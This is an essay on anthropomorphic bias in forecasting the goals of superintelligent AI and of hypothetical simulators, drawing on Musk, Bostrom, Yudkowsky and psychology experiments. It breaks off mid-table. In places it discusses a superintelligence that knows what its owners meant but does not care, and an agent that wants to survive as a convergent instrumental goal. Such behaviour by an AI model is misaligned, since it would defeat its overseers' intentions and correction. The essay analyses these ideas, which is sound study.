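# Anthropomorphic bias in predicting the goals of future minds and of those who might simulate us

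## What it means to predict the motives of a mind nobody has met

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human motives, feelings or ways of thinking to something that is not human. Anthropomorphic bias is the error that results when people do this out of habit, without evidence about the thing itself. The habit does little harm with cars and vending machines, but it causes more trouble in two debates about minds that nobody has met. One is about what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would want. The other is about what the makers of our world would want if we live in a simulation. Nobody can observe either kind of mind, so people tend to ask what they themselves would want.

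Elon Musk gave an example of each in a single conversation. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why an AI that was good at finding the truth in physics would go on to care about human consciousness. Musk answered that the mission of xAI, the AI company he founded, is to understand the universe, and that an AI with that mission would want to see how humanity develops, because a future with people in it is more interesting than one with "a bunch of rocks". Fortune (2023) had already reported him telling a Twitter audience that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity".

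A little later, Musk argued that if our world is a simulation, the most interesting outcome is also the most likely, because whoever runs it will end it once it gets dull. He pointed out that we also end our own simulations when they get boring.

Both arguments depend on a premise about what somebody wants. The argument that xAI's mission would lead an AI to keep humans alive assumes that training will give the AI that mission as its aim, that the AI will pursue it by seeking out whatever is interesting, that its sense of the interesting resembles ours, and that people going about their lives are more interesting than anything else it could make from the same matter and energy. Patel questioned the last assumption, asking why the AI would not find its own robots more interesting. Musk replied that a few more identical robots would add very little, while killing humanity would destroy irreplaceable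 information. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, asks why the AI would not make the robots different from one another. Humans may well be more interesting than rocks, but the argument requires them to be more interesting than every alternative, including varied robots.

The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object to an earlier step. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that chess programs win without feeling any drive to win, and argue that a superintelligence could likewise learn about the world and test hypotheses without anything like curiosity. This is a good reason to doubt that curiosity must come with intelligence, but a weaker reason to accept their further view that a superintelligence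 probably would not have it, since the chess example shows only that a machine can do without the feeling. Musk conceded to Patel that he was talking about probabilities and that an AI might not keep to its mission.

The simulation argument needs a premise about the simulator, which here means whoever runs a simulated world. (Writers on language models also use the word for a model that imitates characters.) Musk supposes that the simulator runs the world to watch it and would get bored by the same things we would. If so, it follows reasonably well that simulators would end the dull worlds and most of the surviving ones would be lively. But an engineer who simulates the air flowing over a wing runs the simulation until she has her answer, whether or not it is interesting to watch.

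### Goals and what they explain

An agent's goal system determines which outcomes the agent works towards and how it derives smaller goals from them. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gives the simple example of a household thermostat that turns on the heating at 72 degrees and the air conditioning at 74, and so steers the house towards 73. A mind is more complex. It has a picture of the world as it is and another of the world as it should be, and it chooses the action it predicts will lead from the first to the second.

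What an agent does depends on its beliefs as much as on its wants. In Yudkowsky's example, a mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes things wet will set the sponge on fire instead of putting it in water. Anyone who saw only the burning sponge and didn't share that belief would get the mind's goal exactly wrong.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. Someone opens her car door to get in, gets in to drive to work, and drives to work to earn money. If she can work from home tomorrow, she won't have that reason to open the car door. If she wants the money to make her children happy, and wants their happiness for its own sake, then their happiness is a final goal and the other goals are instrumental.

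Yudkowsky calls final goals "supergoals" and the goals that serve them "subgoals". He describes a subgoal as getting its value from the outcome it leads to, in proportion to the probability that it will lead there. Suppose an outcome has a desirability of 14.81, and an event has an 83% chance of bringing it about. The event then inherits a desirability of 0.83 × 14.81, or about 12.29. It loses that value if the outcome stops being worth having or the event no longer seems likely to lead to it. A supergoal's value does not depend on a further outcome. Yudkowsky blames many of the mistakes in speculation about AI on confusing supergoals with subgoals.

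He also observes that it is unclear at what level a person's final goals are found. They could be in the person's declared philosophy, in their emotions, or in pleasure and pain. So people who use themselves as the model for an unknown mind are relying on an example whose own goals are hard to identify.

### Anthropomorphism and its opposite

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) introduces anthropomorphism with the everyday example of a driver who complains that the car didn't want to start. Hardly anyone who says this means it literally. The mistake of anthropomorphism gets more tempting as machines get cleverer, because a clever machine does have something like goals, though it is an open question what they are.

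Yudkowsky compares how a man and an AI might respond to being punched on the nose. The man will feel the urge to punch back, whether or not it would do him any good. An AI with no such instinct and little experience of people might conclude that it should stand somewhere else next time. If it knew more about people, it might work out that the punch was deliberate and ask the attacker to stop wanting to hit it. To decide to hit back, it would have to understand that people are less likely to strike someone who retaliates, and then judge that the benefit was worth the trouble. Retaliation would be an instrumental goal for this AI, adopted or dropped as the facts required, whereas in the man it is closer to a reflex. An observer who expected the AI to hold a grudge would be assuming it had that reflex, with no evidence that anything in its design produces one.

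Attributing human motives to a future mind isn't always biased, because how the mind was made can be a reason to expect them. Bostrom thinks a digital mind copied in fine detail from a human brain might inherit the original's motives, though he warns that the copying could corrupt them.

People also err in the other direction. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares use "mechanomorphism" for the assumption that a machine must act blindly, rigidly or without understanding because it is a machine. Their main example is Garry Kasparov, who as world chess champion told an interviewer in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him, since a machine would always remain a tool. In 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue offered him a pawn in a way he had thought no computer could, a move he called "wonderful and extremely human". Kasparov won that match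 but lost the next one in 1997. Deep Blue found such moves by searching through enormous numbers of positions, without the intuition he thought they required.

The same assumption turns up in stories where an AI wipes out humanity by carrying on with its task, never realising that its owners meant something else. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to cause disaster, but not in this way. They argue that a system good enough at predicting the world would know what its owners meant, and that the danger is that it would not care. They also point out that people can make both errors at once. The machines in *The Matrix* are cold and logical, as people expect machines to be, but they also feel a very human disgust at human emotion.

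### Four strengths of claim

A sentence such as "a superintelligence would want X" can mean several things. Evidence that is enough to support one meaning may be useless for another, so it helps to name them.

- A possibility claim: some possible mind would want X.
- A majority claim: most minds, under a stated distribution, would want X.
- A convergence claim: nearly every capable agent would have reason to want X.
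- A particular claim: this system will want X.

A claim that some possible mind has a given property is easy to satisfy because there are so many possible minds. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that a billion yes-or-no design choices allow 2^1,000,000,000 possible designs, and the claim is true if any one of them has the property. The orthogonality thesis is a claim of this kind. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Yudkowsky writes in *Orthogonality Thesis* that this means at least one such agent is possible, and that it implies nothing about what a human researcher would want to build.

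A claim about what most minds would want has no definite meaning until someone specifies which minds it covers and how they are weighted. It might cover all possible designs, counted one by one, all the minds that evolution produces, or all the systems that AI companies will train in the next ten years. The answer can be completely different for each of these groups. Bostrom would not be surprised if an intelligent alien cared about food, injury and offspring, because it would have evolved, but he sees no such reason to expect these concerns in an artificial mind.

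Convergence claims are about things that would be useful to an agent whatever its final goals, so they can be made without knowing those goals. For example, an agent that wants something done next year generally has a reason to be around next year, even if it places no value on survival for its own sake. This reasoning can predict only instrumental goals, not what the agent wants to survive for.

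A particular claim, such as Musk's about what an xAI model would do with us, requires evidence about who designed the system, what they intended it to want, whether they succeeded, and whether its motives were copied from a human. Some of its other motives can be predicted from convergent reasons, since certain subgoals are useful for many different final goals.

People easily move from the weakest of these claims to the strongest. The Effective Altruism Forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* collects examples of this. Bostrom argued that an intelligent agent *could* have almost any goal, and he imagines one that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. In one of the post's examples, David Denkenberger and colleagues cite him when they describe the goals of a future AI as "essentially arbitrary", in a comparison of work on AI safety with work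 on emergency food supplies.

The possibility of a sand-counter shows that a sufficiently intelligent AI need not be kind, but it doesn't show that the one somebody builds will be indifferent to human beings. To predict that, one has to reason roughly that almost all possible goals leave human beings out, so the superintelligence that gets built will almost certainly leave them out too. This treats developers as though they picked a goal at random, which they don't. The post's author points out that most developers want human-compatible motives in what they build, and that this may prove no harder to achieve than anything else. It may also prove very hard, but only evidence about training could show that.

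Bostrom's own wording may have added to the confusion. He warns in a footnote that even if an AI could logically have a given goal, giving it that goal may not be easy in practice. But he also writes that an AI with a simple goal like sand-counting would be easier to create than one with human-like values, which is a claim about engineering and needs engineering evidence. The post reports two small polls on what the thesis implies. In the first, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In the second, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and the post acknowledges that the first question was ambiguous, but readers do seem to take very different claims from the same thesis.

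Treating a possible motive as a likely one can comfort people as easily as it can alarm them. A superintelligence could find us fascinating, but that is no reason to expect that one built by xAI will.

### How the two discussions met

The debates about AI motives and about simulators took shape within a few months of each other, among people who read each other's drafts. On 15 June 2001, Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* through the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In this near-book-length account of how to design the goal system of a benevolent AI, he calls anthropomorphic thinking "the curse of futurists". That spring, Bostrom was circulating a draft of his paper on simulations. The economist Robin Hanson read it and had written a response by 14 March, which he revised on 26 June. Bostrom thanked both Hanson and Yudkowsky when the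 paper came out.

In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) argues that at least one of three possibilities is true. The first is that almost no civilizations at our level survive to become "posthuman", his word for having most of the technology that physical law allows. The second is that almost no posthuman civilizations run many ancestor-simulations, which are simulations of their own past detailed enough that the people in them are conscious. The third is that almost everyone with experiences like ours is living in a simulation. His argument does not settle which is true. Going further requires asking what posthumans would want, because the second possibility could be true simply because they have no interest in running ancestor-simulations. Bostrom notes that many people today would run them if they could, but he wonders whether posthumans would find such desires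 silly.

In *How To Live In A Simulation*, Hanson (2001) reasoned by analogy from the simulations people make now to those our descendants will make, and so expected entertainment to be their main purpose. He posted his revision eleven days after Yudkowsky warned against this style of reasoning, but Yudkowsky had in mind an AI designed from scratch, while Hanson meant our descendants, who would at least have started out as people like us. Hanson allowed that their reasons for running simulations would differ from ours in ways nobody can anticipate, and offered the analogy only as a rough guide.

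## Why people model other minds on their own

When people try to work out what somebody else wants, they often start by imagining how they would react in that person's place, then adjust for the differences they know about. Suppose a woman who loves hot food is making a curry for a guest who doesn't. She puts in half the chilli she would want herself, and the guest still can't finish it. She allowed for the difference, but she started from her own taste and stopped adjusting once the curry seemed mild to her.

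Egocentric inference means using one's own beliefs or wishes as a guide to someone else's. It works well enough between people. A cook can use her own tastes to guess what her guests will like, because most of them are more like her than unlike her, and she can also ask them or watch their faces. Someone who predicts the goals of a superintelligence or a simulator this way has to adjust much further from their own, doesn't know in which direction, and gets no reaction to learn from.

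### How far people adjust

Researchers can compare people's guesses about existing AI systems with what those systems do. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) had 300 Americans make nine decisions, most of them about small sums of money. In one, they chose how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger, and in another, how many to bet on a gamble with a 35% chance of tripling the stake. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose in the same situations on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for coming within 10% of the right answer. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, though the researchers didn't tell participants which model it was.

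On average, the participants gave the stranger 27 tokens and predicted that the chatbot would give 32, but it gave 49. They had adjusted in the right direction, but by only about a fifth of the difference between their own choice and the chatbot's, and this was their best result. In a number-guessing game, they adjusted by 8% of the difference. In the gamble, they adjusted in the wrong direction. They bet 32 tokens themselves and expected the chatbot to bet 36, but it bet 12.

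Each person's predictions also leaned towards that person's own choices. Generous people expected a generous chatbot, and cautious people expected a cautious one. He and colleagues describe a prediction as a sum:

prediction = ρ × (own choice) + (1 − ρ) × (average human choice) + r × (AI's choice − average human choice)

Here ρ is how strongly the person's own choice pulls on the prediction, and r is the share of the real difference between the AI and people that the person allows for. Someone who knew what the chatbot would do would have ρ = 0 and r = 1. Across the nine problems the estimates of ρ ran from 0.15 to 0.49, and those of r from 0.08 to 0.20. (The estimate of r measures distance and ignores direction, so the gamble scores 0.15 even though the participants moved away from the right answer.)

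To test whether participants were just repeating the numbers they had given for themselves, He and colleagues asked them to predict how the chatbot would share 200 tokens, a problem the participants had not faced. Their generosity in the other sharing problems still predicted their answers. Experience with AI made no clear difference. When 300 other people predicted the choices of fellow participants, their own choices influenced their predictions about as strongly. Averaged over the nine problems, this influence was 87% as strong for predictions about the AI as for predictions about people.

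Some of this is reasonable, because a participant who has no idea how GPT-4o behaves, but knows that it learned from human writing and is acting for a human user, can treat her own choice as evidence about what people choose, and so about what the chatbot will choose. We can't tell from the slopes whether a participant is sure the chatbot shares her tastes or is guessing for lack of better evidence, but in both cases her prediction is better evidence about her than about the chatbot.

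People also make too small an adjustment for the difference between humans and AI when they guess which problems an AI will get wrong. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% of them right, against 67% for people, and it did no worse on the problems that people found hard. Participants expected it to do worse on those. When the share of people who failed a problem rose by 10 percentage points, participants lowered their estimate of another person's chance of solving it by 6.5 points, and their estimate of ChatGPT's chance by 3.2. They seem to have understood that a machine was different and corrected about halfway, when they should have ignored human difficulty altogether. ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and later systems may well fail on different problems, but the result about people's expectations doesn't depend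 on that.

Both experiments show how people reason when they know they are dealing with something that isn't human and money depends on the answer. Neither tested what people think a machine wants for its own sake.

### A method that evolved among humans

Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives an evolutionary explanation of the habit. Suppose a complex trait requires ten genes working together, each carried by half the population. Then only one individual in 1,024 has all ten and benefits from the trait. A gene that depends on other genes spreads only once those others are common, so complex machinery becomes nearly the same throughout a species that reproduces sexually. People differ in temperament and taste, but they share basic emotional equipment. Our ancestors also never met a powerful intelligence that wasn't human, so they could predict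 rivals and allies by consulting their own minds, without any theory of how those minds worked.

This explains why the method works between people, and why nothing would have trained us to stop using it for other kinds of mind. But it is an argument from general principles, and we need experiments to show how strong the habit is and how easily people can overcome it.

Yudkowsky's best-known example comes from the covers of old science-fiction magazines, on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. A giant insect with its own evolutionary history would have no reason to find her attractive. Yudkowsky thinks the artist probably never considered the insect's mind at all, rather than reasoning that all minds have similar desires. The woman looked attractive to him, and he treated this as a fact about her that anyone would notice, like her height. The physicist E. T. Jaynes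 called this the mind projection fallacy, in which people mistake something about their own minds for a property of the thing they are thinking about.

The covers are weak evidence of what the artists believed, because an artist had to attract human buyers and would have painted the torn dress whatever he thought about insects. But they still show how someone can make an assumption about another mind without noticing that another mind is involved. Musk's argument about simulators and dull worlds has the same structure, since a world can only be dull to somebody.

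People who notice the assumption may still try to defend the conclusion. Yudkowsky imagines the illustrator replying that the insect, once it has met human women, will realise how much nicer soft skin is than a hard shell, and will re-engineer itself to prefer it. But an insect that likes shells has no reason to want to stop liking them. The illustrator has only moved the human preference from what the insect desires to what it would like to desire. The longer an argument is, the more chances there are to make this mistake. For example, somebody who accepts that an advanced civilization may not start out with our love of stories may still assume that it would learn to love them once it discovered them.

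### What makes people do it more

People anthropomorphise some things more than others. In *On seeing human* (2007), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo attribute this to three factors. People are more likely to see something as human when what they know about humans comes easily to mind and seems to fit. They are also more likely to do so when they want to explain and predict what the thing will do, or when they want company.

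There is some evidence for each. Small children, who know themselves before they know much else, anthropomorphise animals freely and do it less as they learn more about animals. Lonely people are more likely than others to see their pets and gadgets as human. The wish to explain and predict had the least direct evidence, so Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested it in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*. They reasoned that people try hardest to explain unpredictable things, and so should anthropomorphise them most.

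In the first study, 49 students reported how often their computers went wrong and how much the machines seemed to have minds of their own. The two answers had a fairly strong correlation of 0.52. Another 63 students rated how much their computers seemed to have beliefs and desires, and the correlation with how often the computers went wrong was 0.34. This fits the theory, but people whose computers keep crashing may differ from other people in many ways.

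So the researchers ran an experiment in which they varied how predictable the gadgets seemed. Thirty-two people rated 30 gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some read that the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of her when she pressed snooze. Others read that it would do one or the other, with no mention of a choice. Every participant saw both predictable and unpredictable gadgets, and each gadget was described as predictable to half the group and unpredictable to the other half, so the results couldn't depend on which gadgets looked most alive.

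Participants rated how far gadgets, such as an alarm clock, had a mind, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions, and were told to take the questions literally. On a seven-point scale, the unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69. Participants also rated the unpredictable gadgets as less attractive and less efficient, so they weren't just giving higher marks to gadgets they liked. Unpredictability had a consistent but small effect, and both averages are near the bottom of the scale, so most participants still thought that even the unpredictable gadgets hardly had minds.

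In their last study, Waytz and colleagues found that anthropomorphising something makes it seem more predictable and easier to understand, which may be a large part of why people do it. Someone who decides that a crashing computer is stubborn feels that she understands it, though she is no better able to fix it.

A superintelligence or a simulator meets the first two conditions about as well as anything could. Nobody has experience of such minds to use in place of what they know about people, and anyone who believes in them has strong reasons to want to predict them. Loneliness is less clearly a factor.

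### Guessing what God thinks

Psychologists have studied how believers imagine God, which is close to the problem of imagining a simulator. In both cases, people are imagining an unseen and powerful mind whose opinions they can't easily check. The suspicion that believers model God on themselves is very old. *The faces of God in America* quotes the Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who wrote that if horses could draw, they would draw their gods as horses.

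People may model other minds on their own even when they know better. Yudkowsky describes a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, whose participants firmly believed that God could be in many places and attend to many things at once. But when they retold or answered questions about stories involving God, such as God saving people from drowning, they described him as being in one place at a time and finishing one task before starting the next. Another group read the same stories with God replaced by Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. They also treated Uncomp like a person, though less than the first group did with God.

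Some of this may come from storytelling, since a narrator has to tell events one at a time whoever the hero is. But Heiphetz, Lane and colleagues (2018) also write that adults often go back to thinking of God's mind as humanlike. People seem able to hold a sound general view of an unusual mind and lose sight of it when they picture that mind doing something.

In the first four of the seven studies in *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric*, Epley, Converse and colleagues (2009) surveyed Boston rail commuters, Chicago students and national samples of Americans about important social and ethical issues. People gave their own view, the view they thought God held, and the views they thought others held, such as the average American, Bill Gates, President George W. Bush and the baseball player Barry Bonds. Their own views matched the ones they attributed to God more closely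 than the ones they attributed to other people.

This could be because believers adopt the views they attribute to God. They may oppose abortion, for example, because they think God does. The next two studies tested this explanation by changing participants' own opinions. In one, participants read persuasive arguments for or against affirmative action, and those who read the arguments in favour became more likely to say that God was in favour too. In the other, they wrote a speech for or against the death penalty and delivered it to a camera, which tends to shift the speaker's own opinion towards the speech. The opinions they attributed to God moved along with their own, while those they attributed to other people moved less consistently. So believers' own views at least partly shape the views they attribute to God.

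The seventh study in *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric* used brain imaging. When people thought about God's beliefs, their brain activity was similar to when they thought about their own, and areas linked to thinking about oneself were more active than when they thought about another person's beliefs. This fits the other results but adds little evidence, because different lines of reasoning can use the same part of the brain.

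The researchers note that believers often treat God's views as a moral compass, but this compass may "point people further in whatever direction they are already facing". They acknowledge that it could still guide people who are unsure what they think.

Many believers hold that God knows the right answer to every moral question. If such a person becomes convinced that the death penalty is wrong, consistency requires her to think that God opposes it, but not that Bill Gates does. So some of the extra similarity in the experiments between believers' own views and those they attribute to God may come from the belief that God is always right, rather than from a failure to imagine a different mind.

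That idea doesn't carry over to simulators, who could be cruel, mistaken or indifferent to ethics. Several other things don't carry over either. Believers care a great deal whether God agrees with them, while few people need a simulator's approval. The studies were about opinions on human controversies such as the death penalty, which are quite different from reasons for building a world. The participants were Americans, and believers in the God they had in mind can learn something about what he wants from scriptures and clergy.

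The lack of evidence does carry over to simulators, and it is worse there. Participants estimating President Bush's views could remember things he had said. They had less to go on for God's view of affirmative action, and someone guessing what a simulator wants doesn't even have scripture to consult. If people fill such gaps with their own views, guesses about simulators should match the guesser's own views at least as closely as guesses about God do, though this prediction would need to be tested.

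The two experiments that shifted people's views also suggest checking whether a forecast about simulators would change if the forecaster had different tastes but knew the same things about the simulator. For example, we can ask whether Musk would still expect simulators to switch off dull worlds if he enjoyed quiet ones. If the forecast would change, it gives us no information about the simulator, only about the forecaster.

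### Expecting a clever machine to be good

Some people expect a very intelligent machine to know what is right and want to do it, as believers expect of God. Myers and Everett tested how common this expectation is in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), which reports nine studies with 3,895 participants. They preregistered all nine, recording their plans in advance.

In one study, 695 people in Britain read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Some read that experts had found him or it extremely intelligent, and others read that experts had found very low intelligence. Participants rated both the man and the AI as more moral when the description was of high intelligence. The difference in intelligence accounted for about a tenth of the variation in their ratings.

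This could be sensible if "more moral" only meant that a more intelligent machine would understand moral rules better. Myers and Everett therefore separated moral competence (knowing the rules, foreseeing good and bad results, and explaining one's actions) from moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair). They also told participants that intelligence meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those were.

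With these definitions in place, 362 people rated either Tom or OmegaAI twice, first when his or its intelligence was very low and again after a breakthrough had raised it to a superhuman level. The breakthrough was a pill for Tom and an advance in machine learning for OmegaAI. On a seven-point scale, ratings of moral competence rose by about 2.4 points for both, while ratings of moral motivation rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI. In standard deviations, the usual unit for comparing effects between studies, the increases in motivation were 0.56 for Tom and 1.07 for OmegaAI. Participants had learned only that OmegaAI was better at achieving its goals, but they inferred that the goals themselves had become more moral.

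An earlier study of 739 people, which also took ratings before and after a breakthrough, likewise found that ratings of general morality rose more for the AI than for the man. This difference was less reliable than the basic effect, though. It didn't appear for moral motivation when separate groups rated the intelligent and unintelligent versions, or in the final study, where 365 people said directly how much the breakthrough would change the agent's moral motivation. The effects in that study were 0.92 standard deviations for the AI and 0.89 for Tom. Myers and Everett suggest that people see human morality as intuitive but think a machine would have to reason its way to morality. If so, participants may have assumed that Tom was already decent, which left him less room to improve.

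People could trust the AI more without fearing it less. In the study with two sets of ratings, the breakthrough raised trust in OmegaAI by 1.05 standard deviations but lowered its perceived danger by only 0.17, and the evidence for that drop was weak. In the final study, people expected the breakthrough to make the AI both more trustworthy (by 0.78) and more dangerous (by 0.46). In other studies, intelligence made no clear difference to how dangerous the AI seemed. These results make sense if people think a cleverer machine has better motives but could do more damage. In the final study, people who expected the AI's motives to improve more also expected its danger to increase less.

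Anthropomorphism is one possible explanation for this, though Myers and Everett don't treat it as established. Participants may have thought that intelligence and goodness go together in people and assumed the same of the machine. Or they may have assumed that anyone able to build such a machine would take care to make it behave well, although the texts mentioned only a breakthrough in intelligence. The second assumption has some support, since Myers and Everett note that more capable AI systems tend to agree better with human moral judgements, which they attribute to safety training. People who attribute the good behaviour to intelligence itself will be roughly right as long as safety training continues, but they could be badly wrong about a system that never had it, and the orthogonality thesis allows for such a system.

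The finding may not mean that people will expect a civilization advanced enough to simulate us to be kind. Myers and Everett mention a 2022 study by Mika Koverola and colleagues in which people associated superhuman intelligence with immorality when it came from technological enhancement of a human brain. Posthumans, if they are our descendants, might well have such brains. So people's expectations may depend on whether they picture the simulator as a machine or as an enhanced human, even if the two would behave in the same way.

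### How often the habit misleads

In *Anthropomorphism as Cognitive Bias*, the philosopher Mike Dacey argues that anthropomorphism about animals is a heuristic, a quick method that often gives a good enough answer, and not simply a mistake. Like other heuristics, it will go wrong in many cases, but nobody can know which ones, or how, without testing it.

His main example is a photograph of Ham, a chimpanzee, on his way to the capsule that carried him into space in 1961. Ham seems to be grinning with excitement or pride, but in chimpanzees this expression is a sign of fear. People who think Ham looks happy have read his face as if it were human. They have not overestimated his intelligence, since being happy takes no more intelligence than being afraid.

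Morgan's Canon, the standard remedy in animal psychology, is to prefer the explanation that requires the simplest mental process. The rule guards against overestimating animals' minds, and it would not have corrected the mistake about Ham. In other cases it would replace a correct humanlike interpretation with a simpler, wrong one. A rule that future minds must be alien or mechanical has the same problem, because it would replace one untested assumption with another.

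An anthropomorphic prediction can therefore still be correct, because the other mind may really be like ours in the relevant way, as some AI systems turn out to be. But the prediction needs other support. For chatbots, researchers can get it by measurement, as He and colleagues did when they found that people covered between 8% and 20% of the distance. Nobody can take such measurements for a simulator, so we don't know how far the habit of modeling other minds on our own misleads us there, and we have little reason to be confident that a guess based on that habit alone is right or wrong.

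Knowing about the habit may not be enough to control it. Dacey draws on research into racial bias. In one experiment, participants briefly saw a black or a white face and then judged whether a picture showed a tool or a weapon. Those told to avoid using race made more biased errors than those given no such instruction. In a later experiment, people who planned to think the word "safe" whenever they saw a black face became less biased, while those who planned to think "accurate" did not. Dacey concludes that a general instruction to be unbiased does little, and that recalling specific information that contradicts the stereotype works better. He is applying results about race to judgements about animals, which may work differently.

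Dreyfuss and Raux have more direct evidence about machines. They had 117 people choose 60 times whether to give a mathematics problem to a human or an AI. Half the problems were of a type that humans did better on, and half were of a type that the AI did better on. Some participants saw an AI that had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot. The rest saw a "black box" that the text avoided describing as an agent. When participants made their final choice of who would do each type of problem, 34% of the chatbot group gave everything to the AI, including the problems humans were better at, compared with 15% of the black-box group. In the chatbot group, 55% chose the best division of the work, compared with 73% in the black-box group.

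The black-box group did better because they had fewer reminders of a person, not because they had more facts about how good the AI was. Describing a simulator as someone who gets bored brings those reminders back.

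## What the range of possible minds does and does not show

People who object to using human minds as the model for a machine's mind often point out that many other kinds of mind are possible. Human minds are a small, closely related group, and a machine's mind could be very different from all of them. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts based only on our own tastes. Whether future minds will be alien depends on how they come to exist, though many people also treat the range of possible minds as a reason to expect that they will be.

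### A small group of neighbours

The idea of a range of possible minds goes back to *The structure of the space of possible minds*, a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Aaron Sloman. The science writer Philip Ball (2022) describes it in *The Book of Minds*. Sloman observed that the minds of infants, chimpanzees and mice differ from those of human adults, and that even identical computers behave differently when they run different programs. He expected to find many separate divisions, and rejected both a single boundary between things with minds and things without and a smooth scale from less mind to more. He wanted researchers to map these divisions by studying what different minds can do, such as recognise a face or appreciate a poem.

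Sloman was classifying abilities, while Yudkowsky used a similar picture to criticise predictions about AIs. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he says that asking what AIs will be like or what they will do is a trick question, because it assumes that AIs are one kind of thing. He compares the word "AI" to a word for everything that isn't a duck. Nobody can say what non-ducks eat, since they include both cows and bicycles.

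Yudkowsky's map of possible minds shows all humans as a tiny dot. The dot sits inside a region of smarter minds that we would still recognise as people, which sits inside a larger region of whatever those minds might grow into. All other possible minds lie outside these regions. He writes that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. Two AIs need not have any inherited part in common, whereas people and petunias share ATP synthase, a molecular machine that has hardly changed in two billion years.

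Phil Goetz, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, accepted that the space of minds is very large but did not accept the argument about petunias. Two things can share a component and still differ in every way that matters to us. Goetz pointed out that English documents have the word "the" in common, and that this doesn't make *Hamlet* more like an English restaurant menu than like a foreign play.

Bostrom concludes that the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the slapstick comedian Benny Hill are very similar when compared with the full range of possible minds. Their personalities seem very different only because we are used to comparing people with other people. If we saw their brains side by side, we might not be able to tell which was whose, and under a microscope we would see the same types of neuron arranged in the same layers.

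He adds in a footnote that differences which look small can have profound effects. This is also true of goals. Two people with nearly indistinguishable brains can want opposite things for their country. But both probably get hungry, fear injury and care what others think of them, and a machine may do none of these things. So we have to know which AI we are talking about to predict what it will want.

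### All minds and at least one mind

Possible minds vary so much that it is easy to claim that at least one of them does something, but risky to claim that all of them do. Yudkowsky considers every mind whose makeup can be specified in a trillion bits, or yes-or-no choices. A claim that all of these minds do something has 2^1,000,000,000,000 chances to be false.

The number is an upper limit, because most strings of a trillion bits probably describe no mind at all, just as most strings of letters aren't novels. A claim about all minds can still be safe if it follows from mathematics or physics. For example, if minds are programs, then no mind can compute something that no program can compute. The claim that any intelligent being would be curious about its makers has no such support, and a single possible design that lacks this curiosity is enough to refute it.

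Yudkowsky describes two ways people come to make such claims. One is egocentric inference. The other is to imagine a mind doing something they would never do, think of their own reasons against it, and conclude that no such mind could exist. They reason as if something inside the machine, separate from its program, could review the program and reject it. Some people also defend the claim by definition, saying that anything that behaves differently is too stupid to count as a mind. But a machine that isn't curious about us will behave the same way whether or not we call it a mind.

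We can also ask what most minds would do. Arbital adds that even if most designs share a property we dislike, we may still be able to find an exception. Nearly every possible arrangement of metal parts fails to fly, but aircraft companies still build ones that do.

### Why size alone gives no probability

In *The Universe of Minds* (2014), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treats minds as programs and gives a short proof that there are infinitely many. Suppose we copy a mind that has a favourite number and add one to the copy's favourite number. If one different fact is enough to make a different mind, we can repeat this forever. He writes that the differences between human minds are trivial compared with this infinite range, even though about 100 billion people have lived.

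But the same procedure works whatever mind we start from. It can give us infinitely many kind minds that differ only in their favourite numbers, and just as many cruel ones, so we can't find out what share of possible minds are kind by counting them. We have to choose a probability distribution, which sets how much weight each mind gets.

A puzzle named after the mathematician Joseph Bertrand shows how much depends on that choice. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, applies it to AI. The puzzle involves a triangle with equal sides whose corners lie on a circle, and a randomly drawn chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle. The problem is to find the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle.

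- If we choose both ends of the chord at random on the circle, the probability is 1/3.
- If we choose a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles, the probability is 1/2.
- If we choose a random point inside the circle as the middle of the chord, the probability is 1/4.

All three methods are random, so the question has no answer until somebody chooses one of them. Likewise, the question "What would a random mind want?" has no answer until somebody chooses a method for picking the mind at random.

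Suppose specifying human-like goals from scratch takes 100 bits, meaning 100 yes-or-no choices that must all come out right. A simplicity weighting halves a goal's probability for each extra bit in its description, so it gives human-like goals a probability of about 2^-100, or 1 in 10^30.

Now suppose the process that makes the mind already settles 90 of those choices in the human way. Only ten are left to chance, so the probability is 2^-10, or about 1 in 1,000. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how many bits it would take to specify human-like goals or how many of them a given process supplies.

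| Bits the process supplies | Bits left to chance | Probability of human-like goals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | about 1 in 10^30 |
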